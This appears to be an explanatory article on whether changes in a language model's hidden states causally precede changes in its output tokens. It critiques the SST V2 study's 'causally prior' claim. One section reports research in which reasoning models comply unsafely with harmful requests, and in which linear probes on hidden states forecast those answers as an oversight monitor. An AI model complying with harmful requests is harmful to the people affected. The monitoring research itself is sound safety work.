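# Testing whether hidden-state changes in a language model causally precede changes in its output tokens

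## What are hidden states and output tokens, and how can one change before the other?

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, from the text so far. Researchers can record these hidden states and also overwrite them. They sometimes claim that a change in the hidden states caused a later change in the text. For example, the hidden states might shift towards a wrong answer some words before that answer appears. The weak reading of such a claim is temporal precedence, which requires only that an observer sees one change before the other. The strong reading is causal precedence, which requires that the earlier change produced the later one, so that preventing the first would have prevented the second. How far temporal precedence supports causal precedence depends on how a model gets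 from text to hidden states and back to text.

### One decoding step

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one Llama model. The model looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, each vector has 2,560 numbers and the stack has 34 layers.

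A hidden state is the vector that a language model holds at one layer and one token position, so a 34-layer model produces about 3,400 of them for a text of 100 tokens. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. Attention adds information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that position alone. A causal mask limits attention to the current position and earlier ones.

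To get a next token, the model takes the final hidden state *h* at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, the unembedding, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. (Some models also add a fixed vector *b*.) The results are the logits:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

A token has a high logit when its row of the unembedding matrix aligns with the final hidden state. Under greedy decoding, the model emits the token with the highest logit, called the argmax token. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The model then appends the emitted token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

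Attention uses only two vectors per layer from each earlier position, a key and a value. The software stores these in the K/V cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache saves time but adds no information. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that keys and values are fixed functions of the hidden states (and, for keys, of the position number). When they discarded the cache and recomputed everything, six models of up to 4 billion parameters generated exactly the same 30 tokens as with the cache.

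Chatbots usually sample tokens instead of decoding greedily, so their output is partly random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes sampling as adding a random number to each logit and then taking the argmax. If the random numbers come from the right distribution, this draws each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. These numbers are the only source of randomness, because the computation up to the logits is deterministic.

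### A change needs a second run

To show that something changed a hidden state, a researcher needs to compare the state with what it would have been without that thing. Comparing it with the state at the previous position isn't enough, because a hidden state is a vector that differs between positions simply because each position has a different token and more text before it.

Matched runs are two generations from the same prompt that differ in one controlled respect. The first divergence is the first position at which they emit different tokens. The pre-divergence positions are those up to and including the first divergence, because both runs still have the same preceding tokens there. If the runs use sampling, they must also use the same random noise, or the noise becomes a second, uncontrolled difference. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation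 in Large Language Models* by saving the state of the random number generator at each step and reusing it in the second run.

Once the two runs produce different tokens, their later inputs also differ, which makes their hidden states hard to compare. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by feeding the model a fixed token sequence instead of the tokens it generates. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses this method to compare compressed models with the originals. Both versions receive the same prefix at every position, so a disagreement at position 50 cannot come from a different token at position 10.

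Researchers in this area often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, stress that a probe can find "plural" in the hidden state after "The cats" even if plurality isn't what makes the model write "run" instead of "runs".

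Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one state from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the new answer in that setting. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that moving a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while moving a state from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original state is necessary for it.

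Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state instead of copying in a whole state. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the hidden state *h* at some layer and position becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength.

### What "before" can refer to

Layer depth gives one order. Within a single pass, the model computes layer 5 before layer 20, and produces the token after all the layers. Researchers can watch the prediction form across layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, ran Gemma-2-2B on a Wikipedia sentence containing "musical chord into". At the word "chord", the first layers decoded to "chord" itself, the middle layers to nothing sensible, and the layers from 18 upwards to "into", the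 next word. In that model, the shift from decoding to the current token to decoding to the next one happens around layer 17 of 26. So for every token, the answer can normally be read from the hidden state before the model emits it.

*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes an experimental model that can run its whole stack of layers up to four times at one position before it outputs a token, so the hidden state can change before any new text appears.

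In most claims about a model's behaviour, "before" means at an earlier token position. For example, the hidden states might shift at position 40 and the text might change course at position 60. Position order doesn't always match clock time. During generation, the model finishes position 40 before it starts on 41. When it reads a prompt or runs under teacher forcing, it processes all positions in parallel, and may well compute layer 3 at position 41 before layer 30 at position 40. In both cases, the causal mask allows later positions to depend on earlier ones, but never the reverse.

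A claim that "the state changed before the output" is therefore incomplete until it names the axis.

### Two facts that follow from the architecture

Suppose two runs of an ordinary transformer have the same tokens so far, use the same weights, and perform the same operations in the same order and number format. The vectors entering the first layer are then identical, because both runs look up the same tokens in the same table. Each layer applies fixed operations to the states it receives, so if those states are identical at every position, the states leaving the layer are too. Layer by layer, it follows that every hidden state is identical in the two runs.

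If the hidden states of two runs differ at a position before their tokens diverge, something other than the tokens must therefore have caused the difference. Either someone patched or steered a state, the weights differ, or the two computations rounded numbers differently. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because it enters after the logits are computed.

Measurements support this. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) ran 25 prompts twice on each of nine software set-ups, and each set-up reproduced its own logits exactly. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled repeatedly from the same prompts and found that the runs' output distributions were identical at the first step. The distributions diverged only after the runs had drawn different tokens.

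Conversely, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard random initialisation and training, two different token sequences give different final hidden states with probability one. The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth components, so coarse rounding could in principle merge two states, but billions of comparisons on six models produced no collisions. So when two runs differ only in their sampling noise, their hidden states agree up to and including the step where they first sample different tokens, and differ from the next position on. The token always changes before the hidden state, whatever the topic of the text or the size of the model.

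At a single position, the logits are a function of the final hidden state, so with the same unembedding the argmax token cannot change unless that state changes. The state therefore changes before the token by construction, and an experiment that found this order would only confirm the definition of greedy decoding. It would not provide evidence about the particular model.

Two runs use the same unembedding only if they also carry out its arithmetic in the same way. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit number formats and found that the unembedding multiplication was the main stage at which small numerical differences turned into different tokens. Two runs with the same final state could therefore produce different tokens if they computed that multiplication differently. They also need a fixed rule for breaking ties, since Felicio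 found exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps in one common low-precision format.

Under greedy decoding, two runs can first differ in a token only if their final hidden states differ at that position. Since the preceding tokens are the same, the difference in states must come from an outside source. Two greedy runs that match in everything therefore never diverge. Explaining a divergence means identifying the outside source and where it entered the computation.

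### Why a smooth change seems to lead

Hidden states and logits vary continuously, while the emitted token is one item from a list. This difference alone can make the hidden state appear to change before the token does.

Suppose token A has the highest logit, token B has the second highest, and the gap between them is *m*. If no logit moves by more than *e*, the gap can shrink by at most 2*e*, which happens when A falls by *e* and B rises by *e*. The same limit applies to every other token, and they all start at least *m* behind A. The argmax can therefore change only if *m* is at most 2*e*. If *m* is larger, the emitted token stays the same even though the hidden state has changed.

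For a toy case, take a hidden state with two coordinates. Token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's is the second.

| Hidden state | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin | Emitted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.90) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |
| (1.0, 0.95) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A |
| (1.0, 1.05) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 | B |

The hidden state changes in the second row and the output token in the third, so the internal change precedes the visible one by a step, in the weak sense. This lead comes entirely from the threshold between A and B. It also depends on the observer's own threshold, since an observer who ignored movements below 0.1 would see both changes in the same row.

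The rows could instead be three separate runs at increasing steering strengths, all at the same token position. The hidden state would still "change first", but this would mean that it changes at a lower steering strength than the output token, not at an earlier time.

Exceeding the bound makes a token change possible but not certain. If the state moved from (1.0, 0.9) to (5.0, 4.9), both logits would rise by 4 and A would stay 0.1 ahead. The gap between two tokens' logits changes only when the state moves along the difference between their rows in the unembedding. Khorasani and colleagues use this direction to flip a token with the smallest possible push. Du and colleagues give the exact condition for a flip, which is that some rival's logit gains more on the leader's than the amount by which it trailed. Movement along this direction can also widen the gap. Felicio found that compressing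 a model widened close margins about as often as it narrowed them.

In practice, most margins are large compared with the logit changes that small disturbances cause. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* reports a median margin of 2.31 for the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions, with a tenth of the prompts below about 0.35. Running the model in 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit changed the logits on every prompt, but the token changed only among the 39 prompts with margins under 0.25. A slight shift in the hidden state therefore usually leaves the token at that position unchanged, and an observer who waits for a token to change will record a long delay between the two changes.

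The choice of measure also affects when a change appears to begin. Felicio notes that a small disturbance shifts the margin in proportion to its size, whereas KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, grows with the square of its size. If the disturbance is ten times weaker, the margin shift is ten times smaller and the KL divergence is a hundred times smaller. A researcher who tracks KL divergence will therefore tend to date the start of a gradual change later than one who tracks the margin on the same runs.

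### The causal graph

Chatzi and colleagues describe generation as a chain in which the text so far determines a distribution over next tokens, the distribution and the noise determine the token, and the token extends the text. Questions about hidden states require dividing the first step into smaller ones. The tokens so far determine the lowest states, and each layer's states feed the layer above, both at the same position and, through keys and values, at later positions. The final state determines the logits, which together with the noise determine the emitted token. That token is then the input to the lowest layer at the next position.

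Hidden states help produce tokens and tokens help produce hidden states, but there is no causal cycle because each affects only what the model computes later. The state at position 40 helps produce token 40, which helps produce the state at position 41.

A hidden state in a middle layer can affect later text through the token emitted at its own position or through the K/V cache, which bypasses that token. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) describe these as two jobs that a standard transformer uses the same vector for, predicting the next token and storing information for later ones. They built a variant with a separate computation for each job. It predicted held-out text better than the standard design at every size they trained, which is some evidence that the jobs compete. The last layer's output, however, can affect later text only through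 the token, because no further layer turns it into keys and values.

The key-value cache allows a change in a hidden state to affect output tokens later. If an experimenter changes a middle-layer state at position 40, the same token may still come out there because its margin over the runner-up is wide enough. The altered keys and values stay in the cache, though, and twenty positions later they may change the token if the margin there is narrow. In that run, the state changed first and caused the later token to change, which we know because the experimenter introduced the change. If the experimenter instead changes the sampling noise at position 40 so that a different token comes out, the order reverses, with the token differing at position 40 and the hidden states only from position 41. Both experiments use the same weights and prompt and differ only in where the experimenter intervenes.

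## Why does the order matter for claims about what a model is doing?

Researchers learn less about cause and effect by recording a run than by intervening in it. They might find a sign of the final answer in the hidden states at position 40 and the answer itself at position 60. They can then make three claims, each stronger than the last.

A hidden-state change can precede an output in three senses. Temporal precedence is the weakest and means only that the hidden-state change comes first, which a recording is enough to show. Predictive precedence means that the change also helps to forecast the output. For example, a change that appears before every wrong answer is useless as a warning if it also appears before every right answer. Showing predictive precedence requires forecasts on runs that the forecaster hasn't seen. Causal precedence is the strongest and requires an intervention, or assumptions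 strong enough to replace one.

### Warnings, explanations and steering

An early-warning monitor needs only predictive precedence, because a reliable sign of a bad answer is useful even if it plays no part in producing that answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested such a monitor on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models harmful requests, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the models answer from that point, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the ends of sentences.

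On one set of requests to a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. GPT-4.1-nano, given the same reasoning as text, scored 52.1, and guessing at the base rate scored 27.0. Using hidden states from the first 20 sentences, the probe could predict answers that appeared as many as 50 sentences later. In a smaller test, it also did better than seven computer science graduate students, and the students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't.

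None of this shows that the state the probe reads causes the model to comply with a harmful request. An operator can stop the run without knowing whether it does, but someone who wants to prevent the harmful answer by editing that state needs to know, because editing a sign of compliance wouldn't stop the model from complying. Steering therefore requires that the state causally precede the output, as does any explanation of the form "the model wrote this because its hidden state was like that".

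### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger devised the standard test for predictive precedence. A series *X* "Granger-causes" a series *Y* if the past values of *X* improve the forecast of *Y* beyond what *Y*'s own past provides. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, write the condition in terms of variance:

Var(*Y*ₙₑₓₜ | *X*ₚₐₛₜ, *Y*ₚₐₛₜ) < Var(*Y*ₙₑₓₜ | *Y*ₚₐₛₜ)

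Each side is the variance left in the next value of *Y* after the forecaster uses everything to the right of the bar. The improvement must also hold when the forecaster has every other available series.

Now let *X* be the hidden states and *Y* the tokens, counting the prompt as part of *Y*'s past. Tokens are items from a list, so they have no useful variance. The usual substitute is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, written *S* here. The amount by which *X* reduces it is the transfer entropy:

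*TE* = *S*(*Y*ₙₑₓₜ | *Y*ₚₐₛₜ) − *S*(*Y*ₙₑₓₜ | *X*ₚₐₛₜ, *Y*ₚₐₛₜ)

The hidden states Granger-cause the tokens if the transfer entropy (*TE*) from the states to the tokens is above zero. In an ordinary transformer, *TE* is exactly zero because the tokens so far determine the hidden states. An ideal forecaster, which knows the weights and has unlimited computing power, can compute the states from the text. Giving it the states as well doesn't improve its forecast, so the two terms in *TE* are equal.

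Under greedy decoding, both terms are zero because the text so far determines the next token. *Causality Networks* (2014) gives the general rule that a series determined by its own past cannot have a Granger cause. Under sampling, both terms equal the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, because the token is drawn at random after the hidden states are computed.

So the test finds no influence from the computation that produces the token. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe the same failure in a much simpler system. *X* copies a bit from *Y*, and at the next step *Y* copies it back from *X*. *Y* gets its new value entirely from *X*, so the causal influence of *X* on *Y* should be one bit, but the transfer entropy is zero because *Y*'s past already contains that bit. A transformer has the same structure, with the token history in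 place of the old *Y*, the hidden state in place of *X* and the next token in place of the new *Y*.

The test also fails in the opposite direction. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states by trying vocabulary items at each position until one produces the observed state. If past tokens can be recovered from past states, adding them cannot improve an ideal forecast of the next hidden state based on those past states. The test would therefore miss the tokens' influence on hidden states, even though tokens are the model's only input.

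An exception occurs when someone steers the model with a vector that varies from run to run. The hidden states then depend on more than the text, so they can improve even an ideal forecast. A positive result from an ideal forecaster would therefore be evidence that an outside source is acting on the states.

### Forecasters that cannot run the model

Real forecasters are far from ideal, and hidden states often help them a great deal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains why. In classical information theory, processing a message can never add information to it. The paper instead measures how much information a particular observer with limited computing power can extract, and by that measure processing can add information. For example, being told the best move in a chess position informs everyone except a perfect player, who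 could already work it out from the position.

*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much hidden states add to a baseline. A researcher trains one probe on the baseline plus the hidden states, trains another on the baseline alone, and takes the difference in performance. The result depends on which probes the researcher allows. If a probe can be any function, two representations score as equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other without loss.

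Anyone with the model's weights could use the prompt and the written reasoning to recompute the probe's inputs, so the hidden states cannot have held information that the text lacked. The gap between 69.1 and 52.1 in the monitoring experiment therefore measures how much GPT-4.1-nano failed to get out of the text. That is a good reason to use hidden states for monitoring, but it is not evidence about what caused the answer.

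A weak forecaster can even get the direction of influence wrong. Butler and colleagues give a pair of equations in which *X* drives *Y* and *Y* has no effect on *X*:

*X*ₜ = 3.9 *X*ₜ₋₁ (1 − *X*ₜ₋₁)

*Y*ₜ = 3.7 *Y*ₜ₋₁ (1 − *Y*ₜ₋₁ − 0.2 *X*ₜ₋₁)

*X* can be recovered algebraically from the last two values of *Y*, so Butler and colleagues warn that the test would report *Y* as a cause of *X*. But *X*'s last value already determines its next one, so an ideal forecaster would gain nothing from *Y*. The test could give this false result only if the forecaster didn't capture the rule for *X*, which is a real risk with the linear models that Granger used.

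### When the prompt causes both

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a harbour that ends with the word "storm". Five tokens into the description, a probe decodes "storm" from the hidden state, so the state predicts the word forty tokens before the model writes it.

The early hidden state may have no effect on the last word, even if it encodes "storm" before the model outputs it. Attention reaches back to the prompt from every position, so the model can use the instruction directly when it generates the last word. In that case, the prompt caused both the early state and the last word, and removing "storm" from the state at position 5 wouldn't change that word. Alternatively, the model might rely on the early state. A second run whose prompt asks for "calm" wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because under either one the early state and the last word would both change, in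 the same order.

Granger's test doesn't show whether the model uses the early state either. It assumes what Butler and colleagues call causal sufficiency, meaning that no unobserved variable drives both series. If the analyst leaves the prompt out of the forecaster's inputs, that assumption fails, and across many such prompts the early state will help to forecast the last word. If the analyst includes the prompt, the state adds nothing to an ideal forecast. Both results hold whether or not the model uses the state.

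### Readable in one place, used in another

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured how far apart reading and use can be. They studied temporal horizon, the length of time a prompt is about, which is unrelated to the order of tokens. They paired prompts such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" with the same sentence ending "in five years". They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: four from the Qwen3 family, plus Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B. In every model, a linear probe on the hidden states distinguished short horizons from long ones with a peak accuracy of 98.8% to 99.5%, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

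Gupta and Shenk then looked at attention heads, the units within each layer that gather information from other positions. They measured how well a probe could read the horizon from each head's output, how much the model's output changed when they patched that head's output from the long-horizon run into the short-horizon run, and how much it changed when they removed the head. The rank correlations between probe accuracy and the two causal measures ranged from 0.04 to 0.31.

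The rankings agreed on almost none of the top heads. When prompts stated the time span, the ten most readable heads and the ten with the largest patching effect had no heads in common in six of the seven models, and one in common in Qwen3-1.7B. When prompts only implied the time span, the largest overlap was three heads, in Gemma2-2B.

An overlap of zero between the ten most readable heads and the ten with the largest causal effects is close to what chance would produce. Two unrelated top tens would share about half a head on average in Gemma2-2B, which has 208 heads, and almost none in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600. The result means that a head's readability is a poor guide to its use, but not that the model tends not to use its most readable heads. Probes on the median head were also 93% to 98% accurate, so the heads with large causal effects probably encode the horizon too, though less readably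 than the top ten. Pythia-12B is an exception, because its two sets of heads largely overlapped when Gupta and Shenk used a low threshold for counting a head as causal.

The readable information also affects the output. When Gupta and Shenk patched only the component of the hidden state along the short-to-long direction, the output still changed in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect was close to zero. They could not tell whether that was a real difference or a fault in the run. Much of the causal effect seems to come from the feed-forward networks. In the Qwen and Llama models, 72% to 89% of these networks passed the threshold for a causal effect, compared with 3% to 10% of attention heads.

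### Claims that need a route around the text

Some critics argue that a model's written reasoning is after the fact, meaning that the model had already settled on its answer and the reasoning made no difference. For this to be true, the early hidden state must determine the answer through the stored keys and values, bypassing the reasoning tokens. If the early state instead shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning then produces the answer, the written reasoning does make a difference. The early state causally precedes the answer in both accounts, so both are consistent with a probe reading the answer before the reasoning starts. Distinguishing them requires a mediation analysis, which changes the hidden state while holding the written tokens fixed.

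A model's reports about its own internal states raise the same problem. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a report counts as introspection only if the internal state is causally connected to what the report says. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

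The accuracy of a model's report about its own state is, on its own, weak evidence that the state caused the report, because training can cause both. It might give a model a preference and separately teach it to state that preference. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) use "causal bypassing" to describe cases where an intervention makes the report true without the report depending on the state. The only experiment they knew of that ruled this out was Lindsey's.

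Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as "dust", to a Claude model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement doesn't explain the result.

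The order of the tokens helps distinguish a report that comes directly from the hidden state from one the model infers from its own text. In one failed trial, the model first wrote that it detected nothing, then wrote the word "amphitheaters" out of context, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The hidden state caused that report, but quite possibly through the text, since the model could have inferred the injection from its own odd word. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept.

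In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed prompt, or nowhere. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not have located the injection by reading its own output. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma-3-12B named the right one in 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44%, against 10% for guessing. The conditions were favourable, since they tuned the injection layer and strength for accuracy and kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in calibration. False alarms were also common in some settings. With shuffled digits as labels, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

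Zou and colleagues also traced part of the path from the injection to the answer. In each model, they found a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affected whether the model reported any position. When they patched those heads' outputs back to their values from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even though the injected vector was still in place. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it named. When they redirected these later heads' attention to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though less reliably in Gemma.

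## What did the test across matched runs find, and could it have found the opposite?

Identical greedy runs never diverge, so a researcher has to introduce a difference between them to see a hidden state change before a token does. Aviss varied the amount of computation. The SST V2 model can run its whole stack of layers one to four times before it emits a token, so Aviss gave it each question four times, changing only the number of passes. In all 198 questions, a large change in the hidden states came before the first different token or at the same position. Aviss concluded that the hidden-state change was "causally prior" to the output.

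The test found zero exceptions in 198 questions, but this is not strong evidence because the count would have been zero whatever the tokens did. In every question, the hidden states changed at the first generated position, and no token can differ earlier than that.

### How the model carries a state forward

SST V2, which Aviss built from Google's Gemma 3 27B, has a second route besides attention for information from earlier positions. Each of its 62 layers stores the vector it computed at one position and mixes a little of it into its computation at the next. At position *t*, a layer computes:

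*h*′ = (1 − *α*) *h* + *α* norm(*C*ₜ₋₁)

*C*ₜ = *h*′ + FFN(norm(*h*′))

Here *h* is the hidden state after attention, *C*ₜ₋₁ is the vector that the same layer stored at the previous position, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and FFN is the layer's feed-forward network. The layer passes the result, *C*ₜ, to the next layer and stores it in place of *C*ₜ₋₁.

Each layer has a separate learned weight *α* for each of its 5,376 dimensions. The weights all started at about 0.027 and ended training between 0.024 and 0.035, so the stored vector makes up about 3% of the mix. If a dimension is 2.0 in *h* and 1.0 in the rescaled stored vector, a weight of 0.03 moves it to 1.97. This change is small, but every layer makes one and passes the result to the next.

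When the model makes several passes at one position, the first pass mixes in the vectors from the previous position, and each later pass mixes in the vectors from the pass before it. The token comes from the last pass.

Aviss's earlier *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) added a stored state to a Llama model without any training, and that model needed several passes per token to write coherent text. For V2, Aviss trained the mixing weights, together with small adapters on Gemma's own weights, on 6,579 school maths problems. The training procedure imitated one pass per token, so the model ran with two, three or four passes only at test time.

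Varying the passes gives four matched runs per question, with the same weights, the same prompt and no sampling noise. Aviss points out that a comparison with plain Gemma would have been less clean because fine-tuning had also changed the weights. To check for stray randomness, Aviss had the model answer ten questions five times on the same graphics card with the same batch size, and all five runs produced identical text.

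### Counting which dimensions are largest

The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Aviss recorded the hidden states in all 62 layers for the first ten generated tokens (positions 0 to 9).

To compare two hidden states *u* and *v*, Aviss listed the 1,024 dimensions with the largest absolute values in each, and took the fraction that the two lists have in common:

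overlap(*u*, *v*) = |top(*u*) ∩ top(*v*)| / 1,024

Identical states score 1. Two unrelated states would still score about 0.19 on average, because 1,024 is 19% of 5,376.

A small version of the measure uses vectors of five numbers and lists of two. In the vector *u* = (4, 2.1, 2, 0, 0), the two largest entries are the first and second.

| *v* | Change from *u* | Largest two entries of *v* | Overlap |
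|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −2.1, −2, 0, 0) | Every sign reversed | First, second | 1.0 |
| (40, 21, 20, 0, 0) | Ten times as large | First, second | 1.0 |
| (4, 2, 2.1, 0, 0) | Two entries moved by 0.1 | First, third | 0.5 |

The measure ignores both sign and size. If *u* were a final hidden state, flipping every sign would reverse the token ranking (in a model without an added bias vector), but the overlap would stay at 1. In the third row, by contrast, a tiny movement halves the score. A single swap matters far less with lists of 1,024, but a low score still means only that different dimensions are now the largest. Whether the token changes depends on the margin, which the overlap doesn't measure.

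To decide which scores were low, Aviss fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the 122,760 scores from comparing the one-pass and four-pass runs. One curve covered 86.2% of the scores, with a mean of 0.990 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The other covered 13.8%, with a mean of 0.869 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The curves cross at 0.976, and Aviss calls positions above this stable and those below it low-overlap.

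The same label covers scores just below 0.976, where about 25 of the 1,024 largest dimensions have dropped off the list, and the lowest scores, around 0.30, where about 700 have.

Each position also has 62 scores, one per layer, and the number of low-overlap positions depends on how those scores are combined. Using layers 20 to 35, Aviss counted 353 low-overlap positions out of 1,980. Elsewhere Aviss reports a median of three per question, which would require at least 398 in total, so the paper must use more than one labelling rule.

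After position 0, the positions with low overlap varied between questions. Position 1 had low overlap in 42% of questions and position 3 in 4%.

### Holding the earlier tokens and states fixed

For tests that involve the output, Aviss used only pre-divergence positions, so that different earlier tokens couldn't explain the results.

Even there, extra passes can affect position 7 in two ways. The model makes extra passes at position 7 itself, and its extra passes at positions 0 to 6 changed the vectors it carried forward and presumably also the keys and values that attention reads.

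Aviss isolated the first route by comparing passes within a single run. At position 7 of a four-pass run, for example, this means comparing the token the model would have emitted after the first pass with the one it would have emitted after the fourth. Both passes have the same tokens and states from earlier positions.

At stable positions, extra passes within a run replaced a median of one of the 100 most probable tokens, compared with a median of 20 between runs. So most of the change in output at these positions came from computation at earlier positions, although the model's hidden state at the stable position kept nearly the same list of largest dimensions.

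### Why there were no exceptions

Aviss then asked which came first in each question, a low-overlap position or a token that differed between runs.

| First ten positions | Questions |
|---|---|
| Low overlap and first different token both at position 0 | 75 |
| Low overlap at position 0, first different token at positions 1 to 9 | 66 |
| Low overlap at position 0, no different token yet | 57 |
| Different token before any low overlap | 0 |

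An exception would require a token to differ at a position before the first low overlap. All 198 questions had low overlap at position 0, the first generated token, so no exception was possible. If the real positions of the token changes were replaced with random ones, the last row would still be zero. A count of exceptions has to be compared with a null model, an estimate of how many would occur if the two events were unrelated, and here that estimate is also zero.

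The 75 questions in the first row are ties. The model always computes the hidden state before the token within a position, so these questions show only what the architecture already guarantees.

The 66 questions in the second row are weaker evidence than they seem. Low overlap comes one to nine positions before the token change, but this lead is just the position number of the token change. If the runs first differ at position 7, the lead is seven positions, regardless of how the hidden states changed between positions 1 and 7.

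In the other 57 questions, the runs' texts diverged only after the recording stopped, so the recording doesn't include the hidden states around those changes. These questions count as agreeing with the claim only because of position 0.

The overlap between the one-pass and two-pass runs is always low at position 0. The scores had a mean of 0.635 and a standard deviation of 0.042, so the threshold is about eight standard deviations above the mean. Such uniform scores across 198 different questions suggest that the low overlap comes from the architecture rather than the content.

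An obvious candidate explanation is that the model has no stored vector to mix in at position 0, so its first pass there is the same as an ordinary transformer's and only the second pass includes mixing. At every later position, both passes include mixing. Aviss calls position 0 the cleanest point of comparison because no differences can have arrived from earlier positions. That makes it a good place to measure the effect of an extra pass, but not to test which event comes first, because one of the events always happens there and so the result is decided in advance.

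### Does low overlap go with token changes?

Aviss has a second argument that doesn't depend on order. If large hidden-state changes matter for the output, tokens should change more often where the overlap is low. Aviss counted each pair of runs at each pre-divergence position as one record and found token changes in 251 of 2,090 low-overlap records (12.0%) and 224 of 6,489 stable records (3.5%). The odds are 251 to 1,839 in the first group and 224 to 6,265 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 3.82.

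This result could have gone the other way. But it combines position 0 with the other positions, and position 0 is unusual because it always has low overlap and many runs diverge there.

Aviss's published counts are enough to separate them. Four runs make six pairs, so position 0 supplies 198 × 6 = 1,188 records. If all of them count as low-overlap, they make up 57% of the low-overlap group. The share is similar in Aviss's profile of overlap across layers, which uses 356 low-overlap positions from before the runs diverged. Of those, 198, or 56%, must be position 0.

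In 75 questions, the four runs did not all emit the same token at position 0. If one run differs from the other three, three pairs of runs differ, and any other split produces more. Position 0 therefore accounts for at least 75 × 3 = 225 of the 251 token changes in the low-overlap group, leaving at most 26 for all later positions.

| Records | Number | Token changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 1,188 | At least 225 | At least 18.9% |
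| Later positions, low overlap | 902 | At most 26 | At most 2.9% |
| Later positions, stable | 6,489 | 224 | 3.5% |

After position 0, low-overlap positions were no more likely to have a token change than stable ones. The odds ratio of 3.82 comes from position 0. This calculation assumes that position 0 counts as low-overlap in all six pairs, including the comparison of three passes with four. If Aviss labelled it stable in some pairs, the figures would change.

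By the same arithmetic, at most 250 token changes happened after position 0, and 224 of them, about nine in ten, happened at positions that Aviss labelled stable, where the overlap was still high. This fits badly with the claim that hidden states change before output tokens do.

The hidden states still matter, because the final state at the point of divergence must have differed, but the difference was too small, or of the wrong kind, for the overlap measure to register. Many of these changes probably built up from earlier positions, which would fit the median of 20 replaced tokens between runs. The counts are consistent with either the large change at position 0 starting the process or each position adding a little.

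The significance tests also call for some caution. The 8,579 records come from only 198 questions, and the six pairs for each question reuse the same four runs, so one unusual run affects three records at once. Treating the records as independent observations makes *p*-values too small.

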